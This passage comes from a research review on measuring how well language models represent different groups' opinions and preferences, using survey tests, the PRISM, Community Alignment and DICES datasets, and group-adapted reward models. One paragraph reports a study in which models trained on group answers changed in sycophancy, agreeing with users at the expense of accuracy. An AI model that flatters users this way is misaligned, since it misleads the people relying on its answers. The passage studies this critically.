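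The usual distance measure is insensitive here because countries differ much less from each other than these models differ from people. Chae and colleagues replaced every country's real answers with the six-country average, which removes all national differences. The error was only 9.3% of the median error of the models they tested. A model that gave this same average for Kenya and Germany would therefore have had a much smaller distance than a typical model, without representing either country in particular.

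Some of the flattening may come from the prompts, since the personal details in the third kind did not depend on the country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), however, found a similar pattern, with models' portrayals of all countries bunched near the middle of nearly every cultural scale. As Chae and colleagues acknowledge, the new measure records how much countries differ but not in which direction. The model with the two reversed groups would therefore score a perfect 100%.

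Models also exaggerate the answers of groups within a country. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked Americans how likely they were to read a set of well-known books, and had models predict the answers. When told to answer as Democrats, the models chose "very likely" 25% of the time and "very unlikely" 13% of the time. Real Democrats chose them 12% and 33% of the time. Adding the group's real answers to five similar questions greatly reduced the error compared with naming the group alone.

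### Option order and answer format

A more basic objection is that the score may depend on the questionnaire's format as much as on the model. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They changed only whether the options ran from low to high or high to low, and whether the model replied with a number or with the text of the option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

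Adding a neutral option can change a test's conclusion. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also found such preferences when they offered four options, none of them neutral. When they added "no preference" as a fifth, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

Their attempts to steer the models also went badly. With a prompt designed to evoke a country's culture, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. A prompt optimised on half of the questions and their human answers reduced the ratio to 1.94. By this measure, people from another country were still a better guide to a country's opinions than a model imitating it. The comparison probably makes the models look worse than they are, because each model answered with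 randomness turned off, while a country's figure averages people who disagree and so tends towards the middle of the scale. Even a model that always picked a country's most common answer could be far from that country's average.

Switching from multiple choice to other formats raises the same difficulty. Merzlyakova and colleagues tested three small models on 158 OpinionQA questions about gender and part of the stereotype test BBQ, asking each question as multiple choice, as a statement to rate on a scale, and as an open question. The format changed the measured outcomes substantially and sometimes reversed rankings. One BBQ item describes a girl who finds her maths class too easy and a boy who is afraid of failing it, then asks who is bad at maths. Google's Gemma chose "undetermined" in the multiple-choice version and strongly disagreed on the rating scale that the boy was bad at maths,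 but it answered the open question with "The boy."

In the OpinionQA study, Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether alignment on multiple-choice questions carries over to conversation. This matters for any claim that a model serves a group of people, because people usually talk to assistants in free text. Models in the study refused only 1% or 2% of the multiple-choice questions, even though developers encourage some models not to take sides on contentious issues.

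### How far better methods answer the objections

Defenders of survey tests can point out that people are also sensitive to question format, and that survey researchers handle this by varying the format, not by giving up on surveys. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and shuffled options, and their main results held. Elle's finding that different reward models rank groups in similar orders also suggests that comparisons between groups can be steadier than absolute scores. Khan and colleagues themselves say that their results don't make such tests "fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and try to break their own results.

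Some of the apparent failure comes from how researchers read a model's answers. Meister and colleagues compared three methods on OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and their book survey: taking the probabilities of the answer letters, asking for a sequence of 30 answers, and asking the model to state the percentages. They scored each method by total variation, where lower is better.

| Method | GPT-4's average total variation |
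|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 0.550 |
| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 |
| Equal shares for every option, with no model | 0.363 |

GPT-4 did worse than a guess of equal shares for every answer when its estimates were taken from its letter probabilities, but much better than that guess when it stated the percentages. In a simpler experiment that shows why, the researchers told models how often a biased coin lands heads and had them simulate a flip. The letter probabilities were far from the stated bias, although the models could report the bias correctly and write out a sequence of flips that roughly followed it. Both founding studies relied on letter probabilities, so they probably underestimated how well their models could describe groups.

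This answers only part of the objection. A model that can report that 30% of a group holds some view may still never express that view when it answers as a member of the group. Stated percentages are useful to someone studying public opinion, but a person asking for advice gets an ordinary answer rather than a percentage. The best scores are also less impressive than they look. On OpinionQA and the book survey, GPT-4's stated percentages had an average error of 0.204, against 0.250 for crowd workers guessing other people's opinions. Meister and colleagues note that people are known to be bad at such guesses, and that nobody would base a social survey on them.

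Training on a group's answers works better than naming the group. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) rewrote OpinionQA's questions as things a user might ask and its options as short arguments, then adapted four small open models to 13 American groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. On new questions where the most common answer differed between groups, the original models favoured a group's most common answer 29.1% of the time. A one-line persona raised this to 30.2%, and direct preference optimization on the group's answers raised it to 40.6%. Agreement with the other groups' most common answers fell slightly after this training, to 28.0%, so the models had learned something about the particular group and not just moved towards popular answers. But they still favoured other answers more often than not, and the test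 doesn't measure how well they represent group members who disagreed with the most common answer.

### Dates, translation and small samples

The survey data can have errors too. Opinions change, so a model can differ from a survey because the survey is old. Approval of a president, one of the topics in OpinionQA, can shift within months. Wu and Bodhwani warn that the effects of translation and survey methods can look like differences in values between countries. Chae and colleagues say that their measure can't separate culture from survey year, translation or response habits, such as a tendency to avoid the ends of a scale.

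Small groups also add noise to these tests. Meister and colleagues drew 30 answers at random from the true distributions in their datasets and found an average total variation of 0.115 between sample and truth. A perfect model of a group would therefore appear to have about this much error if only 30 members had answered the survey, and this is at least half of GPT-4's best error. Zhao and colleagues use a group's most common answer as the target if more than 30 people responded, so some of their targets may be wrong where opinion was closely divided.

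A model's close match to a country on a handful of questions, such as the six that Chae and colleagues used, is weak evidence that it matches the country's opinions on others. Khan and colleagues sorted 65 countries into clusters using six cultural dimensions, then repeated the sorting with fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the clusters matched the originals little better than chance, both for people's answers and for models'. Santurkar and colleagues had already found that models that sided with liberals on most topics sided with conservatives on religion.

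### Matching opinions and serving people

Even a model that reproduced a group's opinions exactly might serve the group's members badly. If 60% of a group wrongly believes that a vaccine is dangerous, a model that matches the group will repeat the error in 60% of its answers. Members who ask about the vaccine probably want to know whether it is safe. On a question of values, such as the death penalty, someone may want the best arguments on each side or help understanding a relative who disagrees, and an answer that repeats the majority view of their age group or party provides neither.

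Santurkar and colleagues similarly describe their own dataset as a probe for finding failures of representation. They warn against treating it as a benchmark to maximise, because a perfect match would reproduce a group's prejudices and steering could create echo chambers. Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it. A tool for estimating public opinion should match the survey, while a tool for public debate may justifiably give a minority's arguments more space than its share of the population.

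Training a model to match a group's opinions more closely can also change behaviour that the opinion score does not measure. Zhao and colleagues tested their adapted models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They used factual questions and posts by people whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. The prompts did not identify the user's group. Models trained on Republicans' answers affirmed the posters less than the original models did in all four cases. Models trained on Democrats' answers affirmed them more in three of the four, and gave up fewer correct answers when a user challenged them. The researchers caution that some of these differences may come from a group's moral outlook carrying over to new situations rather than from a change in sycophancy. They also trained each model only once, so chance in the training could explain some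 of the differences. They did not ask Republicans or Democrats whether they wanted an assistant that behaved this way.

The benefits were also unequal. With the same amount of training data, every group's match improved, but the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups widened on all five attributes, roughly doubling between Democrats and Republicans. Zhao and colleagues do not call this unfair in itself, because some groups' answers may start further from the model's or be less consistent.

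Opinion surveys remain a good way to find groups whose views a model leaves out. If a model never gives an answer that a third of older people would choose, its developers have reason to examine how it treats older users. But a survey records people's opinions, and two people with the same opinion can want quite different answers from an assistant.

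## Datasets that record who preferred which answer

The datasets used to train reward models record which answers people preferred, but most contain little information about those people. A few link every judgement to a profile of the person who made it, so an evaluator can check whether, for example, Brazilians or people over 55 prefer the answers of a model adapted for them.

### From survey to rating in PRISM

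PRISM, which Elle and Li and colleagues used to test reward models, is one of the most detailed of these datasets. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, describe how they collected it in November and December 2023. They recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The participants were born in 75 countries and earned £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. It had six steps:

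1. The participant fills in a survey about their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, work and country. They describe their values in their own words, write instructions for how a language model should behave, and use sliders to show how important they find qualities such as factuality and creativity.
2. They choose a type of conversation. It can be about anything, about something that matters to them, or about something that people in their community disagree on. Kirk and colleagues asked for two of each.
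3. They write an opening message, and up to four of 21 language models answer it.
4. They rate each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The system stores the position as a number from 1 to 100 but doesn't show it.
5. The model with the highest rating continues the conversation. It gives two answers to each new message, and the participant rates both.
6. At the end, the participant rates that model on qualities such as safety and helpfulness, marks how much each quality affected their choice, and describes what an ideal conversation would have been like.

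Of the 1,500 people, 1,396 went on to the conversations. They had 8,011 of them and rated 68,371 answers.

In one conversation, a participant asked whether Jesus was real. The participant chose an answer that gave no opinion and offered information about different beliefs, then rated it 88 for safety and 1 for helpfulness. A preferred answer may therefore be a poor one that was only better than the alternatives.

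The survey's slider ratings also bear on whether a set of preference weights can describe a person. Most participants agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with averages between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. But how important people rated a quality in the survey was only weakly correlated with its importance in their later choices, so weights that someone enters in a settings menu may be a poor guide to the answers they will like. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topics, the models or the design of the task may explain the weak correlation.

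### No model suited a majority

The dataset includes samples from the United Kingdom and the United States, each with a target of at least 300 people, that roughly match the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues used these samples to simulate choosing one model for everybody. They drew a panel of people, found the model the panel rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited the whole sample and groups within it.

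Small panels were more likely to pick a worse model, and panels drawn from one group tended to pick models that suited people outside it less well. In the American sample, panels of 100 White people did slightly better for the population as a whole than representative panels of 100, but worse for people who weren't White.

The most popular model in the American sample was the top choice in only 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared. With four answers, a model no better than the others would win about 25% of the time. This is good evidence for offering people different models, since giving everyone the same model would leave many with one they like less. It doesn't show that people in the same demographic group would choose the same model.

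Some models ranked differently by region. One of Mistral's models ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. However, the rankings of the top ten models also varied considerably when Kirk and colleagues drew 100 participants at random, so chance could account for some of the regional shifts.

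### Who and what PRISM leaves out

All the participants spoke English and had signed up for paid online work. Kirk and colleagues tried to balance the world's regions, but the dataset still skews White, Western and educated. Its two census-matched samples, each from a Western country, add to the Western skew. In a version that later researchers cleaned for analysis, 892 of 1,303 people were White, 91 Asian, 12 Middle Eastern and 8 Indigenous. Participants from countries where few people speak English may also differ a lot from other people there.

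Pay can also affect the ratings. One participant opened a conversation with the single word "municipality" and rated the answer 100 on all seven qualities, then gave 100 for everything in another conversation. Those scores could reflect either satisfaction or haste. Even careful people use sliders differently, so one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 85. Comparing answers that the same person rated avoids most of this problem.

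The models in PRISM date from 2023, and Kirk and colleagues instructed them to answer in 50 words or fewer. The limit kept length from dominating the ratings and made the task less tiring. But it also left PRISM with little evidence about who would want a detailed explanation, a long piece of writing or help with a task that takes an hour. Some participants returned for new experiments in 2025, but the original ratings cover only the 2023 models' short answers.

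Each person also contributed few judgements, with about six conversations on average. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer dataset of values in several countries, describes PRISM as too small to train a separate adapter (a set of add-on parameters) for each country.

### Community Alignment and DICES

A larger dataset can still miss a preference if no answer expresses it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four answers offered are secular, people's choices can't reveal this difference.

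Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to test how common the problem is. Each person saw everyday requests with four answers, including two that expressed opposite values, such as traditional and secular ones. Choices varied widely within every country. They then gave the same requests to 21 language models, whose English answers almost always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The range of the models' answers covered the preferences of only 41% of the people surveyed.

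PRISM has this fault even though its answers come from many models. Zhang and colleagues tried four common ways of adapting a model, and none could reliably teach it traditional values, or values that put economic and physical security first, from PRISM's answers. To fix this, they have one model write four answers together and instruct it to make them "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one answer that put security first from 30% to 53%.

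They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries, about two thirds of them not in English. It covers fewer countries than PRISM but has far more data per country. *PLURAL* kept only the prompts that participants had written themselves, which still left 53,988 rows from India and 32,648 from Brazil. Participants also explained 44% of their choices in words, which can reveal reasons that no list of qualities includes.

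One drawback of the method is that a language model determines which values the answers represent. Another is that the answers differ more from each other than those people ordinarily get from an assistant. A person's strong preference between a religious and a secular reply may not help much in predicting which of two similar replies from competing models they would prefer.

DICES is older and narrower than the other two datasets. Its raters, who live in the United States or India, judged whether a chatbot's side of a conversation was safe, not which answer they preferred. It is still useful because many people judged each conversation. The table compares the three datasets, using the 990-conversation version of DICES.

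| | PRISM | Community Alignment | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 75 (by birth) | 5 | 2 |
| Judgement | Quality of each answer | Preferred answer | Safety of a conversation |
| Conversations per person | About 6 | 26 (median) | About 430 |
| Shared material | Almost none | At least 10 people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers | About 52 people judged each conversation |

### How much group membership explains

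Any dataset with profiles can be split into groups by age or country, and the groups' averages will differ at least slightly. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, measured how much of the disagreement falls between such groups. They searched for safety datasets that record raters' demographics and countries, and found only eight, including PRISM and DICES. They sorted the countries into cultural zones, such as Latin America and Protestant Europe, using a map based on the World Values Survey.

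Their method is a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that divides each rating into parts:

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Hᵢⱼ is the harm that person i sees in item j, and β₀ is the average. uᵢ is the person's general tendency to see more or less harm than others, vⱼ is the item's general tendency to seem harmful, and εᵢⱼ is the remainder. Saakyan and colleagues then added terms for age, gender, ethnicity and cultural zone. If these groups explain why some people are stricter than others, the variation in uᵢ should shrink.

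PRISM needs a different version because almost every item has only one rater. Its model has no vⱼ, but it includes the language model and its provider, the type of conversation, and the person's familiarity with language models. The harm score is 100 minus the safety rating that participants gave at the end of a conversation. These are the differences that were distinguishable from zero when all the terms were in the model:

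| Comparison | Difference in harm score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | −3.3 | −4.8 to −1.8 |
| Indigenous people, compared with White people | −11.6 | −20.9 to −2.4 |
| Confucian zone, compared with English-speaking zone | +8.5 | 2.1 to 14.9 |
| Latin America, compared with English-speaking zone | +4.7 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| Protestant Europe, compared with English-speaking zone | +4.3 | 1.1 to 7.5 |
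| Controversial topic, compared with free choice | +6.1 | 5.2 to 6.9 |
| Topic tied to personal values, compared with free choice | +2.0 | 1.1 to 2.8 |

No age group differed clearly from the others. Black participants saw slightly less harm than White participants (−2.7) when the model had only demographic terms, but adding cultural zones widened the interval until it just included zero. The largest difference, for Indigenous people, is based on eight participants. The model has 18 terms for groups, so about one of their intervals would exclude zero by chance even if the groups did not differ.

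The type of conversation had a larger effect than gender, and its effect was much more certain because the same people took part in all three types. The differences between individuals were larger still. Before Saakyan and colleagues added the groups to their statistical model, differences between people made up 38% of the variation that it divided up, and the provider of the language model made up about 3%. Neither the person nor the language model accounted for the other 59%, which included differences between one person's conversations.

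Adding every demographic and cultural term reduced the standard deviation between people only from 11.8 points to 11.6. Gender, for example, is a weak predictor of how strict a person is. If people's tendencies follow a normal distribution, a woman would tend to see less harm than a man who is otherwise in the same groups in about 58% of such pairs, where 50% would mean no difference.

Group membership explained more of the variance between people in some of the other datasets. In DICES, demographics and culture together accounted for about 13% of it, compared with 4% in PRISM. After adjustment for age, gender and ethnicity, the odds that a rater in India would call a conversation unsafe were about six times those for a rater in the United States. That is roughly the difference between an average rater and one who is a standard deviation stricter. The 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 21, so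 the size of the difference is very uncertain.

In DICES, Asian raters seemed more likely than White raters to see harm when the model included only demographic terms, but this difference disappeared once the model also included country. An evaluator who had collected only ethnicity would have attributed the difference to ethnicity, when it was better explained by where people lived.

Cultural zone improved predictions beyond demographics in six of the eight datasets, including PRISM. But in PRISM, countries' scores on the two value scales the map is based on did not improve predictions. The zones may therefore reflect some other difference between these participants, such as how they use a safety slider or who joins Prolific in each country.

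### Small averages and large disagreements

A group can agree with everyone else on most items and disagree sharply on a few. To find such items, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four broad groups by their values and looked for items that exactly one group would probably consider unsafe. In one dataset, all five raters from more traditional countries objected to a comment mocking the Catholic Church, while none of the eight raters from secular countries that value self-expression did.

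About 10% of items in most of the datasets fit this description, as did 13% in DICES. If nobody from the objecting group had taken part, these items would have passed as safe. This is a good reason to recruit widely even when group membership explains little of the overall variation.

The 10% is a rough figure. A value group needed only three votes on an item to count, so chance must have produced some of the disagreements. With a stricter cut-off, the rate fell to about 3%. On most of the graded scales, the measure also counts any rating above "completely safe" as unsafe. These results concern safety, and groups might explain more or less of people's preferences between two harmless answers.

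### Groups that ask different questions

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so a group's ratings reflect what its members asked as well as what they liked. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether people's identities predicted their topics, after accounting for the type of conversation. Of the effects they tested, 11% were significant at the 1% level, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and people in every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

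Two groups with exactly the same taste can appear to prefer different models if they ask about different topics. Suppose everyone prefers model A to model B for 70% of questions about cooking but only 40% of questions about politics. One group asks about cooking 80% of the time and politics 20% of the time, and another does the reverse. Model A's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64% in the first group and 46% in the second. An evaluator might conclude that the second group needs a different model, even though both groups would agree on any given question.

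In PRISM, Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in those where participants could choose any topic, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Kirk and colleagues therefore compared models on a balanced subset of 6,669 conversations, in which each participant had equal numbers of all three conversation types. This removes differences in how many controversial conversations each group had, but the topics may still differ, with one group discussing abortion and another immigration.

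The gender difference in PRISM's safety ratings is hard to interpret. Women in PRISM saw less harm than men did. But women saw more harm in two of the other datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analysed, one of generated images and one of harmful topics, where large numbers of people judged the same items. The women in PRISM may have asked about safer subjects or had a different idea of what safety means in a chatbot. They also rated the model they had liked best, not a random one.

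Evaluators can reduce the confusion in two ways. The first is to compare groups within a topic, which works where enough people asked similar things. Kirk and colleagues found that most small clusters of similar prompts came from a mix of people. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked whether God exists, and individuals still rated the answers differently. The second is to give everyone the same prompts and answers, as DICES does and Community Alignment does in part.

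Shared prompts are better for testing whether groups have different tastes, and people's own prompts for testing how well a model serves them in practice. If older people often ask about elections, a model that answers those questions badly serves them badly, even if younger people would dislike the same answers. An evaluation of an adapted model needs both kinds of test to establish that the remedy in this case is better answers about elections, not a special model for older people.

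### How many judgements a group needs

Even with ideal prompts, a group's result may be too uncertain to use. Ten judgements from one person contain less information about a group than one judgement from each of ten people, because a person's judgements tend to resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if two judgements by the same person are no more alike than judgements by different people, and 1 if they are always the same. When k people make m judgements each, the number of independent judgements that would carry the same information is

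n = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose 40 members of a group each compare ten pairs of answers, and ρ is 0.1. The 400 judgements then give as much information as 400 / 1.9, or about 210, independent ones. For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 210), or about 7 percentage points. Treating all 400 judgements as independent would wrongly give a margin of about 5 points. The table shows other cases with the same ρ.

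| People | Judgements each | Total | Equivalent independent judgements | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 48 | 32 | 17.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 105 | 9.6 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 211 | 6.8 |
| 40 | 26 | 1,040 | 297 | 5.7 |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 421 | 4.8 |

Recruiting 40 more people helps more than asking the first 40 for 16 more judgements each, although it produces fewer judgements in total. Judgements from the first 40 people can never be worth more than 40 / 0.1 = 400 independent ones, however many each person makes. The first row has as many people as PRISM's Indigenous group and about as many conversations per person. Its margin is so wide that a 60% win rate is compatible with the group preferring either model.

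The right value of ρ depends on the judgement. For PRISM's safety ratings, the share of variation between people implies a value of about 0.38, which would make 400 ratings about as informative as 90 independent ones. Choices between two answers should have a lower value, because someone who rates everything as safe does so for both answers. PRISM can also look larger than it is, since four rated answers to one message yield six pairs. Those pairs share the same message and four ratings, so they provide much less information than six separate comparisons.

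Comparing two groups takes more data than measuring one. With 40 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between their win rates is about 9.5 points. An evaluator who checks 20 groups should expect about one result to fall outside its 95% margin of error by chance.

Intersectional groups, which combine several attributes, shrink quickly. In a representative sample of 300 people, an ethnic group that makes up 13% of the population has 39 members. About 20 of them are women, and if a third of those are over 55, that leaves about seven people. With ten judgements each, the margin of error on their preference rate is 16 points. Even if these women as a group truly preferred an adapted model 60% of the time, in about one study in nine the women sampled would prefer it less than half the time.

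## Models adapted to a group and scored on its recorded judgements

Datasets that link each judgement to a person let researchers test an adapted model offline, meaning without new participants. The researchers train the model on some of a group's judgements, hold back the rest, and check whether the model ranks the held-out answers as members of the group did.

### What counts as a correct ranking

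For a reward model, a held-out pair counts as correct if the answer the person preferred gets the higher score. Accuracy is the share of correct pairs, and guessing gives 50%. A language model can take the same test without a reward model, because its own probabilities rank the answers. Its preference margin for a pair is

log π(y₊ | x) − log π(y₋ | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes answer y to prompt x. A model that is twice as likely to write the preferred answer as the rejected one has a margin of 0.69, and any positive margin counts as correct.

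Disagreement within the group limits accuracy. If 65% of a group's members prefer the more popular answer in every pair, a model that knows only the group can't be right more than 65% of the time, so 63% would be close to the best possible score. Finding this limit requires several members to judge the same pair, which almost never happened in PRISM.

### Holding out conversations, people or groups

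When researchers split the data by conversation, the same person can appear in both the training and test data, so a good score doesn't show that the model has learned about the group beyond those people. Suppose 12 of a group's 20 members like short answers and 8 like long ones. A model that recognises individuals from their wording or favourite topics could rank every held-out pair correctly, but it could do no better than 60% for a new member.

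Splitting the data by person puts all of someone's conversations in either the training set or the test set. The test then shows whether patterns learned from some members hold for others, as any claim about a group requires. But a small group may have only a few people in the test set, however many pairs they judged.

A split by group leaves a whole group out of training. This split can test only models that take a description of the group as input. For example, a model could be trained on the choices of people in neighbouring countries and then tested on Peruvians' choices. Success would mean that descriptions help predict choices even for groups that gave no feedback.

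The choice of baseline matters as much as the split. Suppose an off-the-shelf reward model is right on 58% of Chileans' held-out pairs, and one fine-tuned on other Chileans' judgements is right on 63%. Some of that gain may come from learning what PRISM's participants in general like. If a model trained on participants from every country reaches 62%, only one of the five points is specific to Chile. Scoring Canada's reward model on the Chileans' pairs is another useful check. If it does as well as Chile's own model, Chile's model has learned nothing particular to Chileans.

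### Reward models for seven countries

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model for each of seven countries in PRISM. It leaves out the United States and the United Kingdom, which it treats as the majority, and countries with 20 participants or fewer. It splits the data by person, using 85% of each country's participants for training and 15% for testing.

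Their method, SCPO, compares each country's judgements with the scores of an existing "global" reward model. It has two steps:

1. Drop the training pairs on which the global model clearly agrees with the participant, since these are unlikely to reveal anything distinctive.
2. Give each remaining pair a weight of exp((r₊ − r₋)/β), capped at 1. Here r₊ and r₋ are the global model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers, and β sets how quickly the weight falls.

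For example, a South African participant preferred a poem that the global model scored at 1.18 to one scored at 1.46. With β at 1, this pair gets a weight of 0.76. A Canadian who asked whether Nietzsche was wrong preferred an answer scored at −0.89 to one scored at 0.51, and that pair gets a weight of only 0.25. Oh and colleagues reason that a small disagreement probably reflects a real difference in taste, while a large one is more likely to be an error or an extreme view. The weighting removes some junk, such as an answer about cheesecake that ends in computer code. But it also gives less weight to a group's strongest differences from the majority, which may be the ones its members care about most.

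The table shows accuracy on held-out people for the smaller of two reward models, from OpenAssistant, an open project that collects human feedback. The last column uses SCPO's tuned settings.

| Country | Off the shelf | Fine-tuned on the country | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 | 59.9 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| New Zealand | 56.6 | 62.6 | 62.3 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
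| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Israel | 63.0 | 66.0 | 67.8 |
| Canada | 60.4 | 63.6 | 66.1 |
| Average | 58.6 | 62.1 | 63.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on a country's judgements accounts for most of the gain, and SCPO adds 1.3 points on average. Oh and colleagues did not train a pooled model on all of PRISM, so their results can't show how much of the gain is specific to each country. The off-the-shelf model is the nearest substitute for a pooled one.

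The second reward model, Tülu 3, is larger and newer. Without fine-tuning, it averaged 62.6%, slightly more than the OpenAssistant model after fine-tuning on each country. Fine-tuning Tülu 3 in the same way raised its average to only 62.9%, and the best version of SCPO raised it to 63.0%. Using a better general reward model therefore helped about as much as fine-tuning on the country's own data, and that data added very little to the better model.

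The differences are also small for the size of the test. The published percentages fit a test set of 122 pairs for Mexico and 462 for Chile, so SCPO's lead of 2.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning in Mexico amounts to three pairs. The test set also includes few people, since 15% of 30 participants is four or five. Oh and colleagues report the variation between three training runs, but not how much the results depend on which people were in the test set. They describe no separate validation set, and their tuned settings are the ones with the highest test accuracy in their own comparisons.

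The global model disagreed with the participants on about 41% of the pairs. The tuned SCPO models got 28.7% of these right, and ordinary fine-tuning got 27.4%. Combined with the overall averages, this means SCPO corrected about 12 of the global model's mistakes in every 100 pairs and introduced about 7 new ones. Training only on the disagreements, with no weighting, gave 63.0% accuracy on them but 46.9% overall, which is worse than guessing. That reward model had mostly learned to reverse the global model's rankings.

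As a second check, Oh and colleagues compared the reward models with survey answers from GlobalOpinionQA for the four countries where SCPO had done best on PRISM, among those with usable survey data. Average similarity rose from 83.0% for the global model to 89.7% for SCPO. It rose by about 9 points for Chile, Mexico and Canada, and fell slightly for Australia. The gain is hard to interpret without results for ordinary fine-tuning, or for one country's model on another country's answers. Training may only have brought the scores closer together, which can improve the match with a divided population whatever its opinions.

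### Adapters chosen by a person's profile

*CUMA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison with pooled training that is missing for the country reward models. The method keeps the language model fixed and adds eight adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters. A component called a router takes each piece of text and a description of the user, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand", then picks two adapters and mixes their outputs. All eight adapters train together and the router learns when to use each, so no adapter is assigned to a particular group.

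The argument for this design starts from a simple model of conflicting values. Suppose two equally large groups want answers clustered around two points δ apart, each with a spread of 1. A model that can represent only one cluster fits best when it centres on the midpoint. The midpoint is about 2exp(−δ²/8) times as likely as either group's typical answer, or roughly 2% when δ is 6. Pooled training would then produce answers that almost nobody wants, which Sun and colleagues call mean collapse.

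The mathematics is right, but both assumptions are questionable. A language model isn't limited to one cluster, since it can give each group's answer some of the time or choose between them when the prompt describes the user. Real groups also overlap much more than the second assumption allows. Saakyan and colleagues found that demographics and culture explained only about 4% of the variance between people in PRISM's safety ratings.

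The adapters' results are stronger than the theory behind them. The table shows results on three tests for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The first test is to predict a person's answers to World Values Survey questions, and the second is to predict which of four answers a person chose in Community Alignment. In the third, a judge compares the adapted model's answers to PRISM prompts with the starting model's.

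| Model | Survey answers (accuracy, %) | Community Alignment (accuracy, %) | PRISM (win rate, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7 | 31.2 | – |
| Pooled, all parameters trained | 45.5 | 49.5 | 63.5 |
| Pooled, adapters chosen by text alone | 45.4 | 52.8 | 68.5 |
| CuMA | 50.6 | 57.2 | 74.5 |

CuMA beats full pooled fine-tuning by 5.1, 7.7 and 11.0 points, and by a similar 5.2, 7.3 and 9.7 points when the starting model is Llama 3.1 8B. These gains are among the largest from adapting to people's profiles in offline tests with a pooled baseline.

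The pooled models may also have had group information, though, because the standard prompts for all three datasets include the person's profile. The comparison is therefore probably between two ways of using a profile. An experiment that removed parts of CuMA also suggests this. When Sun and colleagues took the profile away from the router but left it in the prompt, accuracy on survey answers fell from 50.6% to 47.1%. Routing by profile therefore improved accuracy beyond what the model gained from having the profile in the prompt.

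Another weakness is that Sun and colleagues don't say whether they kept each person's judgements together when they split each dataset 10 to 1. They also describe PRISM as having 8,016 participants, but it has about 1,400 people and 8,011 conversations. If they treated conversations as people, the same person could be on both sides of the split, and the model could have learned about individuals.

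Sun and colleagues also ran a stricter test on the survey data, holding out particular combinations of attributes, such as one age, gender and level of education within a country. CuMA's accuracy fell by 2.5 points, to 48.1%, while that of a pooled model with a single adapter fell by 7.7 points, to 32.4%. They describe this as generalising to unseen cultures, but the training data still included other people from the same countries. The result shows that CuMA can handle new combinations of attributes within countries it was trained on, but the test did not cover a country left out entirely.

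The judge on PRISM was GPT-4o, which used the user's profile to choose the answer that suited that user better. Sun and colleagues also trained a second version of each model with rewards from the same kind of judge, which makes those results partly circular. The win rates in the table come from models trained on people's recorded choices instead. CuMA leads by 11.0 points there, compared with 11.6 for the judge-trained versions, so its lead doesn't depend on training on the judge's verdicts.

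The judge's verdicts could still differ from what people want. On pairs that people had judged, its verdicts matched theirs 89.8% of the time on PRISM and 83.3% on Community Alignment. The PRISM figure is far above the 63% or so that the country reward models reached, perhaps because the judge's pairs were easier. Five experts checked 100 samples and gave CuMA a win rate of 74%, compared with 78% from GPT-4o. But the experts set aside their own preferences and judged whether an answer fitted the culture's scores in the World Values Survey. A stereotyped answer could do well by that standard even if the person described in the profile would find it patronising.

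### Values and style in the same profile

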